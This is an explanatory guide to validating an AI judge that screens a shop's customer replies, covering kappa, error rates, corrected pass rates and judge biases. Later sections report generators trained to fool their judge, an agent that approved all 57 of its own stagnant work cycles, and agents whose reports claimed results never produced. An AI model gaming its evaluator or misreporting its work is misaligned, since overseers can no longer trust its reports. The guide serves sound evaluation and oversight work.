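1. Draw a random sample of several hundred replies that the generator wrote for real customers, before looking at the judge's verdicts on them.
2. Have at least two people grade every reply on the judge's own criterion, such as whether the refund period matches the policy. They get the same policy and order record as the judge. They work separately, and they don't see the judge's verdict, the generator's self-score or the name of the model.
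3. Measure how often the people agree with each other. If they often disagree, rewrite the criterion and start again.
4. Settle the remaining disagreements by discussion or with a third person. The settled labels are the reference.
5. Compare the judge with the reference, using replies that played no part in improving the judge's prompt.

Human graders who see the judge's verdict are likely to move towards it, as exam markers do when they see an earlier mark, and the judge would then look more accurate than it is. With only one human grader, the shop couldn't tell whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed. It also wouldn't know how much agreement to expect, since a judge can hardly match people closely when they disagree with each other.

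### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same label. Some of it is due to chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of replies at random will both pass 64% of them and both fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o stands for raw agreement and p_e for chance agreement. For each label, multiply the shares of items to which the two graders give it, then add up the products to get p_e.

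Suppose that two members of the shop's staff grade 100 replies:

| | Second person passes | Second person fails |
|---|---|---|
| First person passes | 75 | 5 |
| First person fails | 5 | 15 |

The judge and the human grader agree on 90 of the 100 replies, and each passes 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

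Ordinary kappa isn't well suited to a scale such as 0 to 5 for tone, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as being as bad as a 0 against a 5. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a gap of five points counts 25 times as much as a gap of one. The two versions can give very different values for the same grades, so a report should name the one it uses.

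### How 102 matching labels out of 105 gave a kappa of 0

Raw agreement is most misleading when bad outputs are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), eleven models wrote code to predict outcomes such as a patient's healthcare costs and explained what the code does. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses on several measures, including whether the explanation described the code accurately. To check the judge on the newer models, one of the researchers graded 105 responses by hand.

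The judge and the researcher agreed about the explanation in 102 of the 105 responses, or 97%. But the judge had called every explanation accurate, and the three disagreements were the three inaccurate ones. Chance agreement is therefore

p_e = (105/105) × (102/105) + (0/105) × (3/105) = 102/105,

exactly the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A program that printed "accurate" every time would have done equally well.

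The judge may still be able to recognise inaccurate explanations, since a judge that catches half of them would miss three in a row one time in eight. On another 45 responses, which the researchers picked because they were hard to score, raw agreement was slightly lower (43 of 45) but kappa was 0.65. On responses from older models, the same judge had reached kappas between 0.84 and 1. Those models gave inaccurate explanations more often, so the judge was tested on more of them.

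The same 105 responses were more evenly split on whether the code itself estimated the right quantity. The judge agreed with the researcher on 104 of them, only two more than on the previous question, and kappa was 0.95.

Zhang and Coston kept the judge but advise reading such figures together with the disagreements behind them. The shop should also count the bad replies in its sample. If 3% of its replies are bad, a random sample of 105 will contain about three bad ones, far too few to show whether the judge stops them.

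### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges from nine companies with human labels on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which people could prefer either answer or call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer.

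On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement on three equally common labels.

Chance agreement alone can't explain such a large gap. The formula gives these values for 85% agreement:

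| How common the labels are | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, equally common | 33% | 0.78 |
| Two labels, equally common | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two labels, 90% and 10% | 82% | 0.17 |

Three balanced labels produce the smallest gap in the table, about 8 points. The paper says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. Norman and colleagues left out every pair that people had called a tie when they calculated raw agreement, but they apparently included those pairs in kappa, since their explanation of it involves three labels. The two figures would then describe different sets of pairs.

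For example, suppose that in 100 pairs, people prefer the first answer 38 times, prefer the second 38 times, and call a tie 24 times, the same share of ties as in Soumik's MT-Bench sample. Suppose also that a judge never calls a tie, picks each position half the time, and agrees with people on 85% of the 76 pairs where they had a preference. It then agrees with them on only 65% of all 100 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.38, so kappa is 0.43. The 21 real judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51.

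The gap in this example is 42 points. It would be 15 points if both measures excluded ties, with a kappa of 0.70, and 22 points if both included them. Using different pairs for the two measures therefore accounts for 20 to 27 points, or about half to two-thirds of the gap.

RewardBench, the benchmark without human ties, supports this explanation. Average agreement there was 91%, so with two balanced labels kappa should be about 9 points lower, and the actual average gap was 10 points. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal answers, the judge and the experts agreed on 79.36% of yes-or-no criteria. Kappa was 0.589, close to the 0.587 that the formula gives for two equally common labels. That judge's raw agreement was below 85%, but its kappa was above 0.48.

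Reporting kappa along with raw agreement is still good advice, as long as both cover the same items. But the shop can't convert its 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.48. If half the replies it graded were good, kappa would be about 0.70, and if 90% were good, it could be as low as 0.17.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

An easier check, which needs no human graders, is to run the judge several times on the same items and see whether its verdicts stay the same. Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a measure where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but it also had the strongest position bias. It received every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favoured each position half the time, but Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988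 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still useless, for example if it always picks the first answer. High repeatability isn't a sign of bias either, since six other judges also scored above 0.95 and none of them favoured a position more than 56% of the time. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might behave differently with normal settings.

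The shop's judge has no positions to swap, but it can still be consistently wrong, for example by misreading the policy the same way every time. Repeating the call would not reveal the error, though a person with the policy could spot it.

The benchmarks also ranked the judges differently. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.47, but was among the worst on JudgeBench, with 0.28. This is partly because the judges scored so close together on MT-Bench that small differences moved them several places. But JudgeBench also tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, instead of the one people prefer. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the top four on all three benchmarks. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore a reason to shortlist a judge, but the shop still has to test it on the shop's own replies.

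### Agreement depends on the task and the reference

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judges on medical material. In 13 of these, agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Kappas from ten studies ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

Agreement was lowest when GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a medical term matched a database entry exactly, was broader, was narrower or was unrelated. It was highest when a panel of four models scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. Agreement was 89% for checks of individual facts in hospital records, but only 73% for ratings of mental-health counselling. It was generally higher on tasks with clear criteria, although the studies also used different judges and numbers of labels. Researchers whose judge did badly may also have been less likely to publish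 the figure.

One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is very lenient. If three experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the judge can be wrong only when all three agree. A developer who reports agreement with people should therefore specify which people and how many of them the judge had to match.

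A judge's measured reliability also depends on the inputs used to test it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. Similarly, testing the shop's judge on ordinary complaints might make it look reliable but show little about how it handles an exception to the refund policy.

Four other papers from 2026 show how much kappa varies outside medicine:

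| What the judge decides | Human reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a legal answer meets a given criterion | Three legal experts, compared one at a time | 0.59 |
| Whether an answer gives both published versions of a disputed fact, only one, or neither | Three graduate students | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Whether a response refuses to help with research misconduct | Consensus of three people | 0.86 and 0.87, for two judges |
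| Whether a proposed formula meets a scientific requirement | Majority of five experts | 0.82 |

The legal judge was Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller than the leading judges in the other tests. It checked one narrow criterion at a time, such as whether the answer gave the correct order of creditors. It still disagreed with the experts on about one criterion in five, so splitting a rubric into small questions doesn't guarantee high agreement.

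The result looks better when the aim is to rank models. Chen and colleagues had the experts grade answers by six models, and the judge ranked 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the experts. Mistakes on single criteria can cancel out when a model's score combines hundreds of criteria. That doesn't help the shop, which sends or holds back one reply at a time.

The disputed facts come from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A typical question is when Mother Teresa was born, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers with both dates in its prompt. Because it had the correct answers, it mostly had to recognise different ways of expressing the same content. The refund check is similar because the policy is in the prompt, but the judge also has to work out which part of the policy applies.

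### When the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a judge's kappa is more informative alongside the kappa between two people. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, sometimes openly and sometimes in disguised form. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal. Three people independently graded 1,000 of the responses, and the kappas between pairs of them ranged from 0.85 to 0.89. The judges' kappas against the people's consensus were 0.86 and 0.87.

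The judges seem to match people here, but comparing a judge with a consensus gives it an advantage over people who are compared with each other. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 82% of items. Their majority is right 97% of the time, so a judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with that majority on about 88%. The judge looks better than the people, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

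A fairer test compares the judge with one person at a time. Meguimtsop and colleagues also did this and found kappas from 0.80 to 0.92. The kappas between people covered a narrower range centred on almost the same value, so the judges seem about as reliable as a single human grader on this task. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, which makes this a favourable case.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for scientific criteria, which are harder to judge. Models proposed formulas for real data, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the formulas met requirements such as staying within physical limits. On 135 items, its kappa against the majority of five experts was 0.82. Kappa was 0.77 on a second judging task and 0.84, with quadratic weights, on a third. All three values were within the range of kappas between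 pairs of experts, but they may overstate how close the judges came to a single expert because the reference was again a majority.

A judge that does slightly worse than human graders, as in the medical test of chatbot responses to people with psychosis, may be acceptable. But the shop would want to know whether the judge's extra mistakes let bad replies through or block good ones.

### Two error rates instead of one agreement figure

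Suppose human graders rate 80 of 100 replies as good. One judge passes all the good replies and 10 of the 20 bad ones. Another judge fails all the bad replies and 10 of the good ones. Both agree with the human graders on 90 replies, but using the first would send 10 bad replies to customers, while using the second would send 10 good replies to staff to check.

Two rates separate these mistakes:

- Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
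- Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

The first judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%. The second has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 100%. In Zhang and Coston's sample of 105 responses, the judge's sensitivity for accurate explanations was 100% and its specificity was 0%. These two figures are more useful for describing the judge than either its 97% agreement or its kappa of 0.

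Because bad replies are scarce, a developer may want people to grade more of the replies that the judge failed. This is efficient but can badly distort both rates. Say the judge passes 800 of 1,000 replies, and people grade 100 of the passed and 100 of the failed ones. They find 9 bad replies among the passed and 81 among the failed. The raw counts give a specificity of 81 out of 90, or 90%. But each passed reply in the sample represents eight replies, and each failed one represents two. The estimate for all 1,000 is therefore 72 bad replies passed and 162 failed, which gives a specificity of about 69%.

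### Correcting the pass rate

If the judge passes 80% of the shop's replies, 80% of them aren't necessarily good. Let T be the true share of good replies, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge passes good replies at the rate Se and bad ones at the rate 1 − Sp, so the observed pass rate is

P = T × Se + (1 − T) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for T gives the corrected pass rate:

T = (P + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

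Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With P = 0.80, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70, T is 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%. In 1,000 replies, about 769 would be good and 231 bad, and the judge's 800 passes would consist of 731 good replies and 69 bad ones.

The size and direction of the correction depend on how many of the replies are good. With the same error rates, a judge would rate 62.5% of replies as good if half were, and 91.8% if 95% were. Its figure is too high when fewer than about 86% of replies are good, and too low when more are. Subtracting a fixed three points every month would therefore be wrong.

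The formula fails when Se + Sp = 1, because it then divides by zero. For example, a judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its verdicts give no information about the true rate. A result above 100% or below 0% suggests either a small sample or error rates that no longer apply. The shop should measure the error rates again after changing the judge's model or prompt, and when customers start writing about a different kind of problem.

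The formula also corrects only the total. It doesn't identify the 69 bad replies among the 800 that the judge passed.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, and the correction magnifies their uncertainty. An approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[P(1 − P)/n + T² × Se(1 − Se)/g + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1),

where n is the number of replies that only the judge has graded, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad replies in the human sample.

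Suppose people grade 400 random replies and find 300 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 285 of the good ones and fails 70 of the bad ones, which gives the same sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70. It then passes 80% of another 1,000 replies. The corrected rate is 76.9%, plus or minus 5.8 percentage points. If the shop treated sensitivity and specificity as exact, it would report a margin of only 3.8 points. Having the judge grade 100,000 replies instead of 1,000 would reduce the 5.8-point margin only to about 4.3 points, because sensitivity and specificity would still be estimated from just 400 human labels.

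The human sample alone gives an estimate of 75%, plus or minus 4.2 points. That is more precise than the judge's corrected figure, so the correction isn't worth using if the 400 labels come from the same stream of replies.

A better way to combine them is to adjust the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 replies by the difference between the people's and the judge's pass rates on the 400. The judge passed 315 of the 400 (78.75%) and the people passed 300 (75%), so the estimate is 80 − 3.75 = 76.25%. The margin of error is 4.1 points if the judge grades 1,000 replies and 3.4 points if it grades 10,000. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference.

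The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful next month, when the shop has new verdicts from the judge but no new human labels. The proportion of bad replies may have changed by then, which would make the old difference of 3.75 points wrong. Sensitivity and specificity may still hold, as long as the bad replies aren't harder to recognise than before.

Published margins of error often cover only part of this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues calculated theirs by redrawing their set of legal questions 20,000 times. The two best models differed by 0.09 points, with an interval from −1.06 to 1.25, so the researchers rightly treat them as tied. Redrawing shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, and it also captures some of the judge's random mistakes. It can't show whether the judge is consistently too lenient with one model, because that leniency is present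 in every redrawn set.

### Why each generator needs its own error rates

Suppose the shop compares two generators, one from the judge's own model family and one from another. Both are actually right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the good replies from each. But it fails only 60% of the bad replies from its own family, perhaps because of self-preference, compared with 80% of the bad replies from the other generator. The shop grades the same number of bad replies from each generator and averages the two rates into a single specificity of 0.70.

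| | Judge's own family | Other family | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Observed pass rate | 78.5% | 72.5% | 6.0 |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity of 0.70 | 74.6% | 65.4% | 9.2 |
| Corrected with each generator's own specificity | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse. It subtracts the same amount from both observed rates and then divides both by 0.65, which widens the false 6-point gap to about 9 points. The average of the two corrected rates is exactly 70%, so a developer who checked only the overall result would conclude that the correction had worked.

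Real differences may be much smaller. Pan and colleagues give the agreement between judge and people separately for four of the generators they tested. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found more complete answers than people did for all four:

| Generator | Complete answers according to people | Complete answers according to the judge | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.75% | 38.76% | 2.0 |
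| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.40% | 41.86% | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.46% | 45.84% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.21% | 36.13% | 0.9 |

The judge was most generous to its own model, but only by about half a point more than to the next one, and the paper doesn't test whether that gap could be due to chance. The four models ranked the same with either set of grades. In Meguimtsop and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 counted 0.98 percentage points more refusals than Claude did among responses from OpenAI's models, and 0.10 points more among Anthropic's. The questions in both papers were fairly clear, and the judge in the first had the reference answers, so neither result rules out a larger difference on a matter such as tone.

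Measuring the rates separately requires many more labels. With 100 bad replies from each generator, the shop could distinguish a specificity of 60% from one of 80%, since the margin on the difference is about 12 points. But even if it also graded 300 good replies from each and had the judge score 1,000 more, the difference between the two corrected pass rates would have a margin of about 9 points. To detect a smaller true difference, the shop would do better to have people grade both generators' replies to the same complaints and compare those grades directly.

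Even with only one generator, the shop faces this problem whenever it switches to a new version. The judge's old error rates were measured on the old version's output, and the new version may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. The shop should have people grade a new sample from each generator and version, and store the resulting error rates under that model's name.

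## Where a separate, blind judge still fails

The judge's sensitivity and specificity describe its performance on one sample of replies. If the shop then uses the judge's verdicts to improve the generator, the replies change, and the judge's error rates can change too, even though its model and prompt stay the same.

### Training the generator on the judge's verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B, a small open model, write four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and grade them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had passed over those it had failed, and ran a second round. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not use its results in training.

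On 1,319 other problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval in a control experiment, the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't widen, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from optimising for the judge's approval.

The judge passed about 96% of correct answers both before and after the training. But its specificity fell from 35% to about 9%, because the training had favoured exactly those wrong answers that the judge failed to catch. Suppose a developer had measured the error rates beforehand and kept using them to correct the pass rate:

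before training: (0.716 + 0.349 − 1) / (0.964 + 0.349 − 1) = 0.21

after training: (0.938 + 0.349 − 1) / (0.964 + 0.349 − 1) = 0.92

The first estimate is right. The second is more than 70 points too high, because its specificity is out of date.

Judges from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge passed in one of the three training runs, the most conservative one:

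| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, whose verdicts guided the training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all pass it | 44% | 55% |

Judges share many errors, so the panel was already poor before the training, and optimisation doesn't explain all of the 55%. Averaged over the three runs, however, the panel's figure rose to 65%. The results were worse when the panel guided the training. It then passed 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a fourth judge that played no part in the training passed 85% instead of 56%.

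Zhou's setup exaggerates the problem on purpose. The model had to answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the training to improve on. The pass rate can exceed the true accuracy only if the judge passes bad outputs, so the gap cannot exceed the share of bad outputs. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 9 points. With Gemma as both generator and judge, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

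A small gap can still be serious for the shop. If 95% of its replies are good, the pass rate can be at most 5 points too high, but at that maximum, all 50 bad replies in every 1,000 reach customers.

After any training that used the judge's verdicts, people have to grade a new random sample of the replies the judge passed. The sample can't be tiny, because even if 5% of those replies are bad, a sample of 60 will contain no bad replies about one time in twenty.

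### Picking the best draft, or trying again

Selection has the same effect without any training. Zhou had an even smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

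The shop may be doing something similar when it sends a failed reply back for rewriting. Suppose the judge passes 30% of bad replies and the generator keeps making the same mistake in new words. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Using a new judge for each attempt doesn't prevent this. The shop can limit the generator to one rewrite and then give the reply to a person.

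Choosing between prompts has this problem too. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) modeled a developer who tries many changes that don't help and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. With 99 useless changes and independent random errors, the developer accepts about four of them, and the score rises by 2.5 standard deviations. If the shop measures each prompt on 400 replies with a true pass rate of 80%, one standard deviation is 2 points, so it would expect an apparent improvement of about 5 points with no real one.

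Testing the winning prompt on new replies removes this error, but it doesn't remove a bias of the judge itself. If the chosen prompt produces wordier replies and the judge likes wordy replies, the judge will also like the new ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this as

overstatement of the gain = λ × increase in the first judge's bias,

where λ is the degree to which the second grader shares that bias. If the bias has raised the score by 10 points and a second judge shares half of it, the second judge overstates the gain by 5 points. A different company's model doesn't guarantee a low λ, as Zhou's results show. Estimating λ requires a grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts.

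### Having the judge answer first

Zhou also found that the judge passed only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the other answer throughout. When it was instead told to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt, it still passed 71.9%. The judge could solve nearly all these problems, but the answer it was shown had anchored its judgment.

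Hiding the generator's self-score doesn't remove every anchor, because the reply itself contains one. For the refund period, the shop can hide that anchor too. It first gives the judge only the complaint, the policy and the order record, and asks which period applies. The judge would answer ten days without having seen the reply's promise of two days. Ordinary code then compares the judge's answer with the period in the reply.

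The method needs a question with a definite answer, so it can't grade tone. It also needs a judge that can find the answer. On the programming problems, the larger judges did better when they wrote their own solutions first, but the smallest judge did slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong.

### Tasks the judge cannot solve

A judge with no reference answer and nothing else to check against may have to solve the task in order to grade it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a judge solves a question with k possible answers, passes the answer it is grading if the two match, and chooses evenly among the wrong options when it errs. If it is right with probability c, then

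AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1)).

With five options, a judge that guesses is right 20% of the time (c = 0.2) and has an AUROC of 0.5, so its grades don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge that is right 60% of the time has an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC is lower if the judge and the generator tend to choose the same wrong option.

The measurements fit the formula reasonably well. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option questions in research mathematics, and its AUROC was 0.49, below the formula's maximum of 0.54. On factual questions, it solved 56.7% and its AUROC was 0.735. Both AUROCs compare right and wrong answers to the same question. When the researchers compared answers across questions, the factual AUROC rose to 0.855, partly because the judge gave higher grades to answers on easy questions, which are more often right. The shop's judge could look good in validation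 for the same reason, so it is worth checking whether it can tell a good reply from a bad one to the same complaint.

The researchers also let a judge decide which rewrites of an agent's instructions to keep. On research mathematics, the final instructions scored 23.8%, compared with 35.0% when the rewrites to keep were chosen at random. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and even when a program with the correct answers chose the rewrites, the score was just 36.3%. Still, using a judge that can't do the task may be worse than choosing at random.

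*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports raw scores that exaggerate the link between solving a question and grading it correctly. The eleven judges' F1 scores for recognising correct answers were between 86% and 91% on exam questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33% and 55% on the others. But the graded models also did better on the first group, and the judges tended to pass answers, which raises a judge's score wherever most answers are right. After the researchers accounted for this, the correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases.

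*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models which solve more problems are also better judges. That finding compares models, whereas Lin and colleagues compared questions for the same model, so the two results are compatible. A judge that can solve a particular question may still grade an answer to it incorrectly.

Judges tend to accept answers, which makes an incompetent judge hard to notice. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges and found that 60 to 65% of the best three judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and at least six of eight judges accepted a third of them. A judge's approval may therefore be only weak evidence that an answer is correct. When models checked their own solutions in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), they were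 less than twice as likely to approve a sound solution as an unsound one. If half the solutions are sound, such an approval raises the probability that a solution is sound from 50% to at most 67%.

Before relying on a judge, a developer can have it solve a few dozen tasks with known answers. Any it fails to finish should count as unsolved. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the questions it finished, but 62.6% of all the questions.

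### What a reference answer can't fix

A judge with a reference answer has less need to solve the task itself, but it still has to compare the output with the reference correctly. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), judges had a reference for every problem. Even under the strictest rule for passing a proof, people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the judges passed.

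A reference that contains only the final answer also doesn't help the judge check the generator's method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for science solutions that reach the correct result by an invalid shortcut, such as narrowing down a number by trial and error when the problem calls for analysis. Most of the judges' errors were missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

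Some judges disregard the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and asked thirteen judges whether an answer matched the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy, however, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

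The shop's judge could make this mistake if the policy is unusual or changed last week. To find out, the shop can replace "ten days" with "thirty days" in a copy of the policy and regrade some stored replies. If a reply that promises thirty days still fails, the judge isn't using the policy.

Reference answers can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 100 questions from a physics benchmark. After up to five attempts, the benchmark's grader rejected the answers to 56 of them. Experts attributed 13 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 40 to the grader and 3 to the model. With the faulty questions removed and the grading corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. The grader was a program that compares formulas, so its 40 errors don't show how often a language-model judge would err. But a language-model judge that relied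 on the 13 faulty entries would probably have rejected the correct answers too.

Faulty references matter more as generators improve. Suppose 2% of the references are wrong. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, most disagreements with the reference come from generator errors. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, about two in three disagreements come from reference errors. In that case, a person should check every disagreement before counting it as a generator error.

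### Claims that the text can't settle

If the generator writes "We have issued your refund," the judge can't verify that from the reply and the policy. It would need to see the payment system's records, so using a stronger model as the judge wouldn't help.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, propose an evaluator for agents that work on their own for weeks. It runs as a separate process and reads databases, version history, web analytics and a log that nobody can overwrite, ignoring the agent's own account. If these sources show no improvement and the agent can't point to real work, the evaluator saves a rejection that the agent must read before starting again.

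The idea came from a web service whose agent judged its own progress. The agent approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After the operators switched to an outside evaluator, the agent moved from writing analyses to releasing changes. But the operators changed the goal from new analysis to real results at the same time, so we can't tell from this one case which change mattered.

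Park and Choi then ran a small experiment in which an agent edited a web page to get more sign-ups. The outside evaluator here received the number of sign-ups from simulated users, rather than reading databases or version history, and accepted a change only if that number rose. A second evaluator, a strong language model, read all the files and the exact changes but didn't see the number. A third accepted whatever the agent reported as an improvement. Each ran three times, for six cycles each time.

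| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Average sign-ups at the end (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 77 |
| Strong judge reading the files | 44% | 87 |
| Number of sign-ups | 0% | 113 |

The zero follows from the acceptance rule, so it isn't a finding. The judge's result is more informative but is based on only 18 changes. The judge accepted nine, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight real improvements.

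One objection is that the researchers wrote the simulation and so decided which changes would work. It calculated sign-ups from four features, such as page size and the number of steps, and the judge could not know how much each one counted. Park and Choi reply that many plausible ideas also fail in experiments with real users. That supports the general point, but the 44% applies only to their simulation. A second task makes the point more convincing, because the same judge accepted no useless changes when the files showed whether a change met the goal.

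Outside data can mislead as well. The agent once removed email confirmation for new users. Sign-ups rose, so the outside evaluator accepted the change, but the judge rejected it on the reasonable grounds that it would add unverified accounts.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence, from mistakes in scientific work by AI agents. Some reports claimed results that the agent's code didn't produce, or described methods that, according to the logs, the agent never used. On 50 projects, a judge that could open the code, logs and data had a kappa of 0.75 with human experts, compared with 0.53 for a judge that read only the transcript. The judge with file access also had a detailed rubric and an automatic check on the quality of its analysis, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. The largest gain was in the share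 of mistakes found, which rose from 63.5% to 80.7%, as one would expect if some mistakes are visible only in the files.

### What blindness costs, and when to lift it

The work of Fei and colleagues is also a reason not to hide too much from the judge. A judge that receives only the finished report can't tell if the agent never ran the experiment, so it also needs the logs and code.

The generator's stated doubts are harder to classify. Suppose it notes, "I couldn't find the delivery date, so I assumed last Monday." This is partly an opinion about the reply, which could anchor the judge, but it also points to a possible mistake that the judge couldn't see in a fluent reply. The generator's reasoning can also help the judge find a mistake when it contains a wrong step.

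The shop can use this information without giving up blind grading:

1. The judge grades the reply blind, and the software saves the verdict so that nothing later can overwrite it.
2. The software looks at the hidden notes if the judge answered "cannot tell", if the generator expressed doubt about a fact in the reply, or if a mistake would be expensive.
3. A new call receives the doubt as a neutral question, such as "Does the order record contain a delivery date?", together with the record.
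4. A confirmed doubt sends a passed reply to a person. The generator's reasoning can't turn a fail into a pass unless a record supports it.

The last rule is deliberately one-sided because generators tend to overrate their work, so an admission of doubt is more notable than a claim of confidence. The procedure is based on the anchoring experiments, but they didn't test it, so the shop should measure whether the generator's doubts help identify bad replies. Suppose the blind judge passes 870 of 1,000 replies, 15 of them bad, and the generator had expressed doubt about 60 of the 870. If its doubts are unrelated to quality, about one of those 60 will be bad. If staff read the 60 and find nine bad replies, they have caught more than half of the judge's misses.

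### Warning signs and outside checks

Text written to influence the judge can also get past a separate, blind judge, because the judge has to read what it grades. The table lists this with the other failures.

| Failure | Warning sign | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Training or selection favours replies that fool the judge | The pass rate rises, but complaints don't fall | People grade a new random sample, including passed replies |
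| The judge can't solve the task | It fails similar tasks with known answers | Tests for code, machine-checked proofs for mathematics, an expert for the rest |
| The judge ignores the reference | Its verdict stays the same when the policy changes | Ordinary code compares the reply with the policy |
| The reference is wrong | Strong models agree with each other but not with the reference | An expert works out the answer again, or a program checks it |
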